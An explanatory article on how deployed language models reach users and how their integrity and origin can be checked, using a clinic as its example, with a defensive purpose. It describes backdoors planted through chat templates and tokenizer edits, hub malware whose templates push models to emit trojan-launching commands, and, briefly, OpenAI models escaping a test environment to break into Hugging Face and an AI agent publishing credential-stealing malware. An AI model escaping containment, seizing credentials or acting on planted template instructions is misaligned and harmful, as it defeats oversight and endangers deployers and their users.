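# Where deployed machine-learning models come from, and how to check their origin and integrity

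## What does a received model consist of, and what can be checked about it?

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. A language model, the kind behind chat assistants, is trained to continue text. Training a capable one from scratch costs more than most organisations can spend, so most people and organisations that run a model use one that someone else trained.

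Many developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. They usually upload them to a model hub, a website that hosts models, such as Hugging Face, Kaggle or ModelScope. Hugging Face alone had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

The publisher is the person or organisation that releases a model under its name. The distributor stores and delivers the model, and may be a hub, a cloud catalogue or an app store. The deployer runs the model and relies on its output. A deployer can download a model from its developer or from a hub, receive one inside an application, or have an application fetch one. It can also train a model locally, which usually means further training a downloaded model.

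Suppose a clinic wants a language model to turn consultation notes into draft referral letters. Patient records must stay in the building, so the model has to run on the clinic's own server, which has one modest graphics card. The clinic chooses a compressed model with about 8 billion weights. It can take any of the three routes: download the model, buy an application from a vendor who has built the model in, or download a base model and train it further on its own past letters.

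### The parts of the package

Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba Cloud's Qwen team, would suit the clinic. Qwen's Hugging Face repository for the model holds fifteen files totaling 16.4 GB. Five of them contain the weights and account for nearly all of that size. The other ten total only about 16 MB, but several of them can change what the model does.

| Part | Where it sits in Qwen3-8B | Size | What it does |
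|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | five safetensors files | 16.4 GB | hold the numbers learned in training |
| Configuration | config.json | 728 bytes | sets the shape of the network |
| Generation settings | generation_config.json | 239 bytes | set how the software picks each next word or word fragment |
| Tokenizer | tokenizer.json and companion files | 11.4 MB for the main file | turns text into numbers and back |
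| Chat template | tokenizer_config.json | 9.73 kB, with other settings | lays out a conversation in the form the model expects |
| Program code | none (a standard library supplies it) | – | builds and runs the network |
| Adapter | none | – | adds a small set of extra weights |

The weights are unusable without the configuration, which specifies details such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the software first builds a network of that shape with random weights, then replaces them with the trained ones.

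Qwen3-8B has 8.2 billion weights at two bytes each, hence the 16.4 GB. Quantisation saves memory by rounding the weights to lower precision. ggml-org's *Qwen3-4B-GGUF* contains copies of a smaller model in the same family, which take up 8.05 GB at 16 bits per weight, 4.28 GB at 8 bits and 2.5 GB at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the clinic's model would shrink by the same ratio to about 5 GB. The rounding changes every weight file and can change some answers.

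A language model works on numbers, so the tokenizer splits the input into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation) and replaces each with its number from a fixed list. It uses the same list to convert the model's output back into text. The list is a plain text file. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a study from the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed single entries in such a list. After one edit, when a user asked for a folder's contents, the model produced the correct number for the listing command, but the tokenizer converted it into a command that deletes a settings file, and that command reached the computer. Another edit sent every web address in the output through a server chosen by the attacker. Editing the list can also change how the model reads input. In NVIDIA's example, a model has learned in training that token 3499 means "admit". An attacker who assigns that number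 to another word makes the model read that word as "admit".

The chat template is a program, although it looks like formatting. A base model, which has had only its first round of training, just continues text. To make it answer questions, developers fine-tune it, or train it further, on conversations with markers that show who is speaking. The template puts those markers into each new conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models that were made from the same base model but use entirely different markers. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Templates contain conditions and loops, and the one for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*.

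Ordinary publishers routinely use templates to steer a model's behaviour. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* shows that Qwen3's template can switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would go. The prompt format listed for *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, a compressed copy of a later model, places an instruction to think carefully before the deployer's own instructions. These additions are not malicious, but a deployer who never opens the template will not know about them and would also miss a malicious one.

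Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how much damage a hostile template can do. They left the weights of eighteen models untouched and added fewer than ten lines to each template. When the user's message contained the phrase "please answer precisely", the new lines inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The team tested the clean and altered templates, with and without the phrase, on 500 factual questions per condition. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template was used with the phrase, and changed by less than two percentage points on average in the other conditions. One model's answer to a question about what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son changed from the priesthood, which is correct, to medicine, and was just as fluent. This is a backdoor, meaning behaviour that someone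 plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports another attack through the chat template, also without retraining.

Even the 239 bytes of generation settings affect the text a model produces. At each step, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the settings determine how the software chooses one. The Qwen team warns users against always choosing the most likely token, because that can cause endless repetition.

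Most models, including Qwen3-8B, run on code from a standard library. Some have an unusual design and come with their own Python files. Siddiq and colleagues found such custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total. If the deployer turns on the "trust remote code" option, the library downloads those files and runs them with the same access to the machine as any other local program. Loading a model can be unsafe even with the option off. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) showed that some model files can themselves run an attacker's code when loaded, including files in formats that their makers promote as safe.

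An adapter is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer resources. Training leaves the base model's weights unchanged and produces a small set of additional weights, which the deployer loads on top. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* lists BERT, an older language model, at about 420 MB and one type of adapter for it at 260 KB. The adapter is useless without its base, which its settings file identifies. In the documentation's sample, that file gives the base's name but leaves the version field empty, so anyone who loads the adapter gets it on top of whatever files are currently under that name. A deployer can also merge the adapter and base into one full-sized model, whose file layout doesn't show that they were ever separate.

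The clinic will probably not see these parts as separate files. Compressed models are mostly distributed in a format called GGUF, which packs everything into one file. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, provides for the weights, network settings, tokenizer and chat template, along with descriptive fields for the author, the organisation, who quantised the model and which parent model it came from. These descriptive fields don't prove the model's origin, because they are free text and whoever makes the file can type anything into them.

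Quantised models are often made by strangers. Fogel and colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of quantised models on Hugging Face use the GGUF format, and say that the original developers typically release only full-precision weights and leave the compression to volunteers. Qwen is an exception for Qwen3-8B, offering its own GGUF files at five levels of compression. Anyone else who compresses Qwen3-8B and uploads the result has made a derivative, a new model built from an earlier one, and is its publisher, whatever name appears in the title.

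### Four claims about one file

Anyone who hands over a model makes four claims about it, or lets the receiver assume them:

- the files are unchanged since a stated moment, such as their release (integrity);
- they come from the publisher they name (authenticity);
- the model was made as described, from the stated data, code and earlier models (its history, or provenance);
- it behaves acceptably in the use the deployer has in mind.

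People confuse these claims, and "verified model" can mean any of them. The clinic ultimately cares about the behaviour claim, which can be false even when all the others are true.

A model can pass an integrity check and still give false answers on cue. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of their altered models to Hugging Face, where the automatic security scans raised no warning, and later removed them. Anyone who had downloaded one in the meantime would have received exactly the bytes the team had uploaded.

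Authenticity doesn't guarantee that a model behaves well either, since a developer can upload a harmful model under its own real name. Siddiq and colleagues include this in their list of threats, along with a worse one in which an attacker takes over a respected publisher's account and replaces the model there. The claim of authenticity is then false, but the deployer still sees the right name on the right page. Because a false claim can have convincing evidence, it is worth asking what would have to go wrong for any given check to pass by mistake.

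A model can be bad even if its recorded history is accurate. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the supply chain of open models, lists the risk of training on poisoned data, into which someone has planted harmful examples. A publisher who did not know about the poisoning could still document the dataset accurately. Similarly, if the clinic fine-tunes a base model whose tokenizer an attacker has edited, it can log every step of its own training accurately and still inherit the edit, because, as Divyanshu points out, fine-tuning does not rebuild the vocabulary.

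The failures run in the other direction too. An anonymous copy with no documentation may write excellent referral letters.

Integrity, authenticity and history are worth checking mainly because behaviour is so hard to check directly. The clinic could try one of Fogel's altered models on a thousand notes and see nothing wrong if none of them contained the trigger phrase. Comparing the template with the one the original publisher released would expose the extra lines in minutes, but the clinic would need to know which publisher and which release to compare with.

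### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash of 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. So if the publisher states the hash of its release, the clinic can compute the hash of the file it received and compare the two. This check is reliable only if the clinic got the publisher's hash from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace the file on a web page can often replace the hash printed beside it.

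A hash depends only on a file's bytes, so a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B has a different hash from the original whether or not someone has tampered with the copy. The original's hash can't be used to tell an honest 4-bit copy from a doctored one. Hashes also cover only the files they were computed from, so checking only the five weight files would miss both the tokenizer edits and the template attack. The hash of a GGUF file, by contrast, covers everything packed inside it.

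For a repository of separate files, a commit hash likewise identifies one exact snapshot of the whole collection. Hugging Face advises users to specify one when they load a model that comes with custom code, in case the code has changed. The files under a model's name can change even without an attacker. Qwen updated tokenizer_config.json about a month after it uploaded the weights, so two clinics that downloaded "Qwen3-8B" a few weeks apart could have the same weights but different settings.

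A hash does not show who released a file, but a signature can. The publisher has a pair of mathematically linked keys, and it keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. It computes the hash of its release and signs that hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash. The deployer has to learn from another source whose key it is. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that model publishers adopt Sigstore, a system that open-source software projects already use for signing. A developer can also sign a statement about how it trained a model, but the signature shows only who made the statement, not whether it is true.

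Hashes are also useful when no attacker is involved. If a hospital elsewhere has tested a compressed Qwen3-8B on medical letters and published the file's hash with its results, the clinic can compare hashes to check whether the hospital tested the same file. If the hashes differ, the results are for a different file, even if the model names are similar.

How much of this the clinic can check depends on how it gets the model. If it downloads Qwen's own GGUF file, it can hash the file and compare it with the published release. If it buys the vendor's application, it may never see the model as a separate file, in which case it has to rely on the vendor's statement of which model is inside. If it fine-tunes a base model on its own letters, it can check the base model before it starts, but the result is a new model that only the clinic has, so there is no published hash to compare it with and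 there are no outside test results to rely on.

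## How do models reach users from developers and model hubs?

If the clinic takes the first route and downloads its model, the files pass through several computers on the way. At each one, somebody can change the files or change which files a name refers to.

### From the developer's storage to the hub

During training, the developer's software regularly saves a copy of the weights to the company's storage. When training ends, staff choose one of these copies, convert it to the release format, add the configuration, tokenizer and chat template, and upload everything to a hub. Before the upload, anyone who can write to that storage, or to the machine that prepares the release, can alter the model without leaving a trace that outsiders can see. The clinic can't check this stage. The developer computes any hashes it publishes from the uploaded files, so they will match even if someone altered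 the weights before the upload.

On Hugging Face the package goes into a repository, which is a folder with a recorded history. Its name gives the account and then the model, so Qwen/Qwen3-8B is the model Qwen3-8B in the account Qwen. A write token is a kind of password that programs use, and anyone who has one for the account can upload new files. A large developer may have given tokens to dozens of employees and several automated systems. Hugging Face can also change the files, since it runs the servers that deliver them.

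The history works like Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of code. Every upload creates a new snapshot, called a commit, with its own commit hash. Weight files are too big for Git to handle well, so the snapshot replaces each one with a small text file containing the weight file's SHA-256 hash. Changing one weight therefore changes both the file's hash and the commit hash.

A branch is a movable label attached to a commit. The default branch is called "main", and it moves to the newest commit each time the publisher uploads something. A program that downloads "Qwen/Qwen3-8B" without specifying a branch, tag or commit gets whatever main points to at the time. Tags such as "v1.0" can also change, because the account holder can delete a tag and attach the same name to another commit.

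To pin a revision, the deployer requests a commit by its hash. Different files would have a different hash, so neither the publisher nor a thief with the publisher's token can move a pinned revision to new files. If the publisher deletes the commit, the download fails, which is inconvenient but safe. Pinning still relies on the hub to look up the commit and send the right files. To protect against an intruder at the hub as well, the deployer has to hash the downloaded files and compare the results with hashes from a source other than the hub.

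An attacker exploited a moving branch in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. An account called Mir2k had published two of them, each with a Windows trojan (a program that gives an attacker remote control) in unused space at the end of the file. The models ran normally because the software that loads them never reads that space. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the chat templates in both models with new ones containing an instruction to start every answer with a command that would unpack and launch the trojan if the user ran it.

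According to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, Mir2k had uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November. Someone could have tested one on the 25th, found nothing odd in its answers, and had their software fetch the rewritten version two days later under the same name. Pinning a revision guarantees that its files stay the same, which is useful only if they were safe to begin with. Here it would have kept out the new template, but the user would still have had the trojan, because downloads from before the 26th contain the hidden program without the trigger, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

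### Who owns a name

Hugging Face gives an unused account name to whoever registers it first, so the clinic has to know from a source outside the hub that Alibaba's team publishes as "Qwen" and not under a similar name. Even employees can mistake an account for their company's official one. A researcher once registered an unverified organisation account in a company's name, and employees joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change.

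Popularity is a poor guide to which account is genuine. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's real Privacy Filter release, copying its description almost word for word, and included a program that downloaded password-stealing malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it was among the site's top trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. An article reposted on longform.social quotes more exact figures from the company's advisory, about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these numbers were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate, so the number of victims is unknown and probably much smaller.

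Another group of impostors used Qwen's name in a campaign that began in September 2026. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories in seven accounts. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, a Russian-language news report, summarises the findings. The attackers presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, an earlier Qwen model, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If the user allowed custom code to run, a script installed a program, disguised as a system process, that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The repository had reached 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and the hub's automatic scanners had not flagged it.

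Pluto Security warned that downloads are not the same as infected servers. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which suggests a modest number of infections. Removing the accounts did little to stop the campaign, since 19 more repositories appeared within days.

Attackers can easily register a new name. In November 2026 the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing a fake version of Meta's Llama model that stole credentials. Five hours later the same account, under a different name, published another malicious repository, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

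A careful user could have noticed the wrong account in all of these cases. Reuse of an abandoned account name is harder to notice, because the name is the one the user expects. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this problem in 2025. When a publisher deletes its account, the name can become available again. A stranger who registers it can create a repository with the same full name as the old one, and every program or tutorial that refers to the old model will then point to the stranger's files.

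When a publisher moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. The redirect stops working if someone else takes over the old account name and creates a repository there. Users who relied on the redirect then get that person's files without any error message.

Unit 42 showed that the problem also affected Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Both offer catalogues of models that customers can deploy, and some entries pointed to Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The team registered such account names and uploaded models containing code that would connect back to its own computers. When it deployed these models through the two catalogues, it gained access to the environments in which they ran. The team used its own test deployments, so no customer was harmed, but a customer who chose the same entry would have had no obvious reason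 to be suspicious.

Unlike checking the account name, pinning the commit hash would have helped here, because the new owner cannot create a commit with the old hash unless it contains the old files.

### Copies beyond the original repository

Many users download models from a mirror instead of the publisher's own repository. A mirror is a second server that holds the same files, perhaps because it is closer or because a company wants to keep an internal copy. The mirror's operator can change any file on it, but users can check for changes by comparing hashes, since every file should have the same hash as the original. A mirror can also be out of date. If the publisher corrects a faulty tokenizer, users of the mirror may keep receiving the old one, whose hash will match the file in an older commit.

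Models from cloud catalogues are harder to check. The provider selects a model, obtains the files and combines them with the software that runs them. The customer often sees only the model's name and an address to send requests to, so it has to rely on the provider to fetch the model correctly and to say which revision is running. Unit 42's test worked because the provider fetched the model by name.

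A small organisation like the clinic is more likely to use a compressed copy. Faisal reports that the hub had 226,310 repositories with GGUF models on 26 November 2026. A compressed copy's hash never matches the original's, so the clinic can use it only to confirm that it received what the person who compressed the model uploaded, including any change that person made to the weights, tokenizer or template.

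The names of these copies can mislead. One of the two Mir2k repositories was called Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF. This name suggests that the file is a GGUF copy of a Qwen model that a publisher called Huihui "abliterated", meaning that its tendency to refuse requests was removed. Only the part before the slash identifies who uploaded the file. The uploader chose the rest, and neither Qwen nor Huihui had to agree to it.

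Programs that run models on a personal computer, such as the popular Ollama, often have their own catalogues. An Ollama user types a short name, and the program fetches a manifest, which lists the model's parts with a SHA-256 hash for each, and then downloads the parts. Checking a part against its hash catches a damaged download. Like a branch in a repository, the name can later refer to different files, because whoever controls the entry (the uploader, for models that users upload) can publish a new manifest under it.

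The hashes in a manifest can also help identify a known bad file when it appears elsewhere. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found. On that day KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a report by a German AI news site, found one of the files still available on Ollama under the name timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber, with 173 downloads. The site could identify the file without downloading it, because the manifest listed the same SHA-256 hash for the model file as Düzgün's analysis. The file carried a template written to make AI agents download and run a script.

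Removing a model from one hub doesn't remove copies elsewhere, including those on users' own disks. When Pluto Security published its findings on the fake Qwen2 models, Hugging Face had already blocked the most popular one, but a copy in another account was still online.

| Where the model is | Who can change the files | Who decides what the name refers to | What the deployer can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
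| Developer's storage | staff and anyone else with write access | the developer | nothing |
| Hub repository | holders of the account's write tokens; the hub | the account holder, as long as it keeps the account | file hashes at a pinned commit |
| Mirror | the mirror's operator | the mirror's operator | file hashes with those of the original |
| Cloud catalogue | the provider; also the hub account, if the provider fetches files by name | the provider | often only the provider's stated revision |
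| Third-party compressed copy | the person who compressed it; the hub | that person | the file hash with the compressor's upload, not with the original |
| Runtime catalogue | the uploader; the catalogue's operator | the uploader or the operator | the hash in the manifest with that of a known file |

### The hub as a single point of trust

Most of these routes depend on Hugging Face, even though they look independent. Volunteers download original models from it to compress, mirrors copy it, and cloud catalogues fetch from it. More than 200,000 companies use the site, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Publishers also tend to rely on the hub to display their files' hashes, so an intruder with enough control over its servers could replace a file and its hash together.

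In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, where they obtained credentials for several services. Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also said it had verified that its software supply chain, meaning its container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and published packages, was clean.

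The second statement is stronger than the first. A company can verify a software package by comparing it with a known good copy or by rebuilding it from source. "No evidence of tampering" means investigators found no sign of it in the records they had. The strength of that finding depends on which actions the systems recorded, whether the intruder could have altered the records, and how many of the millions of repositories anyone compared with earlier copies. The disclosure describes no such comparison for models.

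A blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, similarly argues that finding no unauthorised package release does not prove that the intruder lacked the access to make one. Such a finding also can't cover every possible consequence of stolen credentials. If someone uses a publisher's token to upload a changed model, the repository's history will show an ordinary commit from the right account. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity as a precaution. Even a complete check for tampering would have missed the fake releases described above, because the files were exactly as their uploaders had posted them.

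Still, the finding is real evidence, because the company had over 17,000 recorded events from the attack and had brought in outside forensic specialists. A large-scale replacement of model files would probably have left traces, if only because the new files would not have matched hashes that many users already had. A change to one obscure model would be much easier to miss.

In July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data. According to Elastic, it later reported that the only customer content involved was solutions to cybersecurity test problems in five datasets. On 29 July, Hugging Face also corrected its account of the role of Modal, a cloud company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, explains that the intruder had used an unsecured service run by one of Modal's customers, and that Modal's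 own infrastructure had not been compromised. The correction did not change the finding about public models.

A deployer can check its own model for tampering without relying on the company's investigation. The attack began on 9 July. If the clinic had recorded the hashes of its files outside the hub before then, it could download the same revision again and compare. Matching hashes would show that nobody had changed those files on the hub. If the clinic had no hashes from before the attack, it could ask for them from another organisation with a copy from before 9 July.

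The hub itself may soon have a new owner. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train and run large models, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase had apparently not closed by early December. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it is expected to close in the first half of 2027. Secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automatic summary of Nvidia's stock-market filing, adds that the purchase needs regulators' approval.

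Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's hardware. He also described Nvidia as the hub's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models. After the purchase, a major publisher would own the main distributor of its competitors' models. There is no sign that Nvidia would interfere with them, and it would have a lot to lose if it did. But as under the present owner, the company that runs the servers could change both the files deployers download and the hashes it displays.

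Availability may be the more practical worry. Nvidia's filing lists government restrictions on open models as a risk to the platform. A deployer that depends on a particular revision has good reason to keep its own copy and the hashes.

### What developers check in practice

Besides pinning, Hugging Face advises developers to use trusted sources and review a repository's code, but it doesn't require them to. To study what happens in practice, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched for places where people used any of 16,977 Hugging Face models listed, as of January 2026, in a database of security warnings run by the company Protect AI.

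A model is "flagged" when an automatic scan raises a warning about it. This can happen because a file contains something that could run code when loaded, whether or not the code does any harm, so a flag does not mean that anyone has shown the model to be malicious. For example, the most frequently used model in the study, which accounted for 976 of the references, is a tiny model that Hugging Face maintains for testing software. The study calls the models "vulnerable" but acknowledges that its results depend on how reliable the automatic labels are.

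Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared by name in public code on GitHub, with 21,313 references across 5,040 repositories. A reference doesn't prove that anyone ran the model, so these figures measure possible exposure. They also exclude programs that construct a model's name while running or read it from a settings file the search didn't cover.

The models had spread in other ways too:

| Form of reuse | Flagged models involved | Extent |
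|---|---|---|
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Further fine-tuning | 136 | 419 derivatives, with 22,963 downloads in total |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Only 43 of the 419 derivatives had warnings of their own. The lack of a warning on the other 376 doesn't show whether they were safe or had inherited a problem. Many publishers of derivatives save the weights in a different format, which can remove the cause of the original warning, and the scanner may never have examined some of the others. Nguyen and colleagues studied in detail one model that classifies the sentiment of a text. It appeared in 449 code repositories and had 24 derivatives, of which only four had moved to a safer file format. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, so their users would have seen no warning, even though the parent model had one.

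The team then examined how programs load flagged models. It converted each of 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, into a graph showing how the model's name travels through the program. An algorithm searched the graphs for recurring structures. Removing duplicates left 195 patterns in four broad groups. Some programs passed the name straight to a loading function, some stored it in a variable first, and some sent it through a function of their own. The fourth group loaded the model only if some condition held.

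The researchers found no hash comparison, signature check or other test of where the model came from in any group of patterns. Such a check would most likely have appeared in the conditional group, where a program could, for instance, compute a hash and load the model only if it matched. The conditions in that group had other purposes, such as choosing between models or seeing whether a copy was already on the disk.

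This is strong evidence about common practice, but it has some limits. The method finds frequent patterns, so it would miss a check that only a few projects perform. It would also miss a company that inspects a model once and then has its programs load it from an internal server. The sample consists of public code that uses flagged models, and more careful developers may have avoided those models. Nguyen and colleagues say the patterns do not prove that validation is entirely absent.

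In a narrower analysis, the researchers found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could expose the program to the problem described in the warning. In 553 of them, the program used a loading function with no relevant safeguard or left an available safeguard off. Whether an attack would have succeeded depends on what each file contained, and the researchers did not run the files to test this.

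Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software packages. When a programmer installs a package, the installation tool can write its exact version and hash to a "lockfile", and later installations fail if the hash differs. Other tools compare the list of installed packages with published security warnings and alert the programmer. For models, they found no equivalent tool that ties a name to a verified hash or warns when a program loads a flagged model. They suggest putting such warnings into the few download functions that most model software shares, so that developers would see them without visiting the model's page.

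## What changes when a model arrives through an app or an app store?

The clinic's second route is to buy an application that comes with a model. Suppose the application runs on the doctors' tablets and drafts the letters there. The clinic installs one product with one version number, and somebody else decides which model runs inside it.

### What an app's signature covers

Phones and tablets normally refuse to install an app without a valid signature. On Android, the program and its data come in a package file called an APK, and the signature covers the whole file. Apple's signature on iPhone and iPad apps also covers the packaged data files. Changing a single weight in a packaged model therefore breaks the signature, just as changing the code would. Android also normally refuses an update that is signed with a different key or has a lower version number than the installed app.

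The signature shows which key signed the package, and for new apps on Google Play, Google holds that key. Developers upload their files as a bundle, and Google builds and signs the APKs from it. Either Google or the developer could therefore change a packaged model.

The app's signature is not evidence of where the vendor got the model. If the vendor downloaded it from an impostor's account on a hub, the signature protects the impostor's weights from tampering. The signature also covers only the app package. Files the app downloads later are stored outside the package, so the signature remains valid whatever they contain.

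A model can reach the tablet inside the app package, as a separate download from the store or the app maker's own server, or as part of the operating system, which lets many apps share one model.

| How the model arrives | What protects its files | Who can replace it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the app | the app's signature | the developer, with an app update; the store, if it holds the key | the app's version; the file itself, by unpacking an APK |
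| Separate download from Google Play | Google's delivery, then any check in the app | the developer, with an app update; Google | the app's version |
| Separate download from Apple | Apple's encryption | the developer, after Apple's review; Apple | how much storage the download takes up |
| Download from the maker's server | only the secure connection and any check in the app | whoever controls the server | whatever the app displays |
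| Part of the operating system | the system's seal, or the system maker's delivery | the system's maker | usually only the system's version |

### Models that the store delivers

Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* describes "AI packs", which developers upload together with an app. Google Play can install a pack with the app, in which case the model arrives as a signed APK. It can also download the pack just after installation, or when the app requests it, and these packs go into the app's internal storage. A pack may contain models but no program libraries, so any code that runs the model has to be in the app.

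Google updates AI packs together with the app, so the app's version number identifies the model unless the developer sends different models to different devices, depending on their memory, chip or make. Two doctors with the same version of the letters app could then be running different models, and if the clinic had tested only one of their tablets, it would not have tested the model on the other.

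Apple's equivalent is the asset pack, a bundle of files that Apple stores separately from the app. Apple (2025) named updates to machine-learning models as one use when it introduced its hosting service for these packs. A pack's version is independent of the app's version. Once Apple approves a pack update, the new version replaces the old one for all App Store users, including those who still have an older version of the app. The clinic could therefore test version 2.0 of the letters app for a month and find a different model in it the next morning, without having updated the app.

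Apple does protect the files on their way to the tablet. One of its engineers explained how in a reply to Artemisia in the forum thread *Security architecture and asset protection for Apple-hosted Background Assets*. Apple stores the packs encrypted. The device sends cryptographic evidence that it is a genuine Apple device, and the server responds with the decryption key. If anybody has changed the pack between the server and the device, the decryption fails.

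This is good evidence that the tablet received what Apple's servers sent. It doesn't protect against a thief who takes over an account that can submit packs for the vendor's app. The thief's model would be encrypted in the same way as any other, and only Apple's review could block it.

### Does store review examine the model?

Apple reviews every version of an asset pack before the public can download it. If the developer submits a pack without a new version of the app, Apple reviews it with the app's latest version. On Hugging Face, anyone with an account can publish a model immediately, without prior review.

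But Apple's submission instructions don't describe any test of a model's answers. A reviewer who tried the letters app for a few minutes might notice that it produced nonsense or offensive text, but would have almost no chance of typing the trigger phrase for a backdoor like the one Fogel and colleagues planted. Reviewers also use the latest version of the app, while the approved model goes to users of older versions too.

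App reviewers may not always see the files an app downloads. In *Apple-Hosted Asset Pack Support in App Review*, a developer reported that reviewers kept getting the app's fallback screen because the app couldn't reach its asset packs, although the same packs worked for the public. This is a single report, and the packs held a data library rather than a model, so it shows only that such a failure can happen.

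Review covers even less when developers host the files themselves. According to WWDC Notes' *Meet Background Assets*, a community summary of an Apple talk, the developer has to declare the total size of the first downloads and the web domains they come from. Apple's reviewers check these declarations, but the developer can later change the files on the server, including the model.

Google lets developers release an app and its packs in stages, first to testers and then to a growing share of users. A staged release can catch a model that crashes or gives bad answers, if the early users notice and complain. During the release, two identical tablets in the clinic may have different models for some days.

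### When the app fetches its own model

Many developers must use their own server because language models are too big for the store. Google limits an AI pack to 1.5 GB and all of an app's downloads to 4 GB, measured after compression. *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* (2026) describes a developer who tried to ship language models this way and got error messages for exceeding both limits. The clinic's 8-billion-weight model, at about 5 GB, would not fit either.

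Suppose the vendor therefore publishes version 2.0 of the app without a model. When a doctor first opens the app, it downloads model 1 from the vendor's server. In March the vendor puts model 2 on the server, and the app downloads it overnight and deletes model 1. The app's signature is still valid, because nothing in the signed package has changed. The store has no new version to review, and the doctor still sees version 2.0. The same would have been true if an intruder had put model 2 on the server.

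*DeepPayload*, discussed below, mentions that an attacker could alter the files on their way to the app. A secure web connection (HTTPS) makes this hard, but it doesn't help if the attacker is already on the server. The app itself therefore has to check the model, and there are two good ways to do this.

The simpler one is to put the model's hash in the app, where the app's signature protects it, and have the app reject any file with a different hash. *Nexus* (2026), a system that chooses and runs models on users' own devices, does something similar with its downloads from Hugging Face. It pins each one to a commit that has passed inspection, compares the file with its published SHA-256 hash, and deletes the file if they differ. With the hash inside the app, the vendor can't update the model without releasing a new version of the app. This helps the clinic, because the app's version number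 now identifies the model.

If the vendor wants separate updates, the app needs a signed manifest. The procedure has four steps:

1. The vendor puts its public key in the app and keeps the private key away from the download server.
2. For each new model, the vendor writes a manifest with a version number, an expiry date, and the size and hash of every file, including the tokenizer and chat template. It signs the manifest with the private key.
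3. The app downloads the manifest and checks the signature. It rejects the manifest if the expiry date has passed or the version number is lower than the highest one it has accepted before.
4. The app downloads the files, compares their sizes and hashes with the manifest, and only then replaces the old model.

The version check in the third step is easy to forget. Suppose model 1 had a faulty chat template, which the vendor corrected in model 2. An intruder on the server can't sign a manifest for a new malicious model, but can restore model 1 and its original manifest. The vendor signed that manifest and all the hashes match, so an app that keeps no record of the highest version it has accepted would install the faulty model again.

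A newly installed app has no such record, so the vendor should also build a minimum version number into the app. The expiry date protects against an intruder who leaves the old manifest in place and hides the new one. If model 2 writes worse letters than model 1, the vendor can still go back by re-releasing the old files as version 3.

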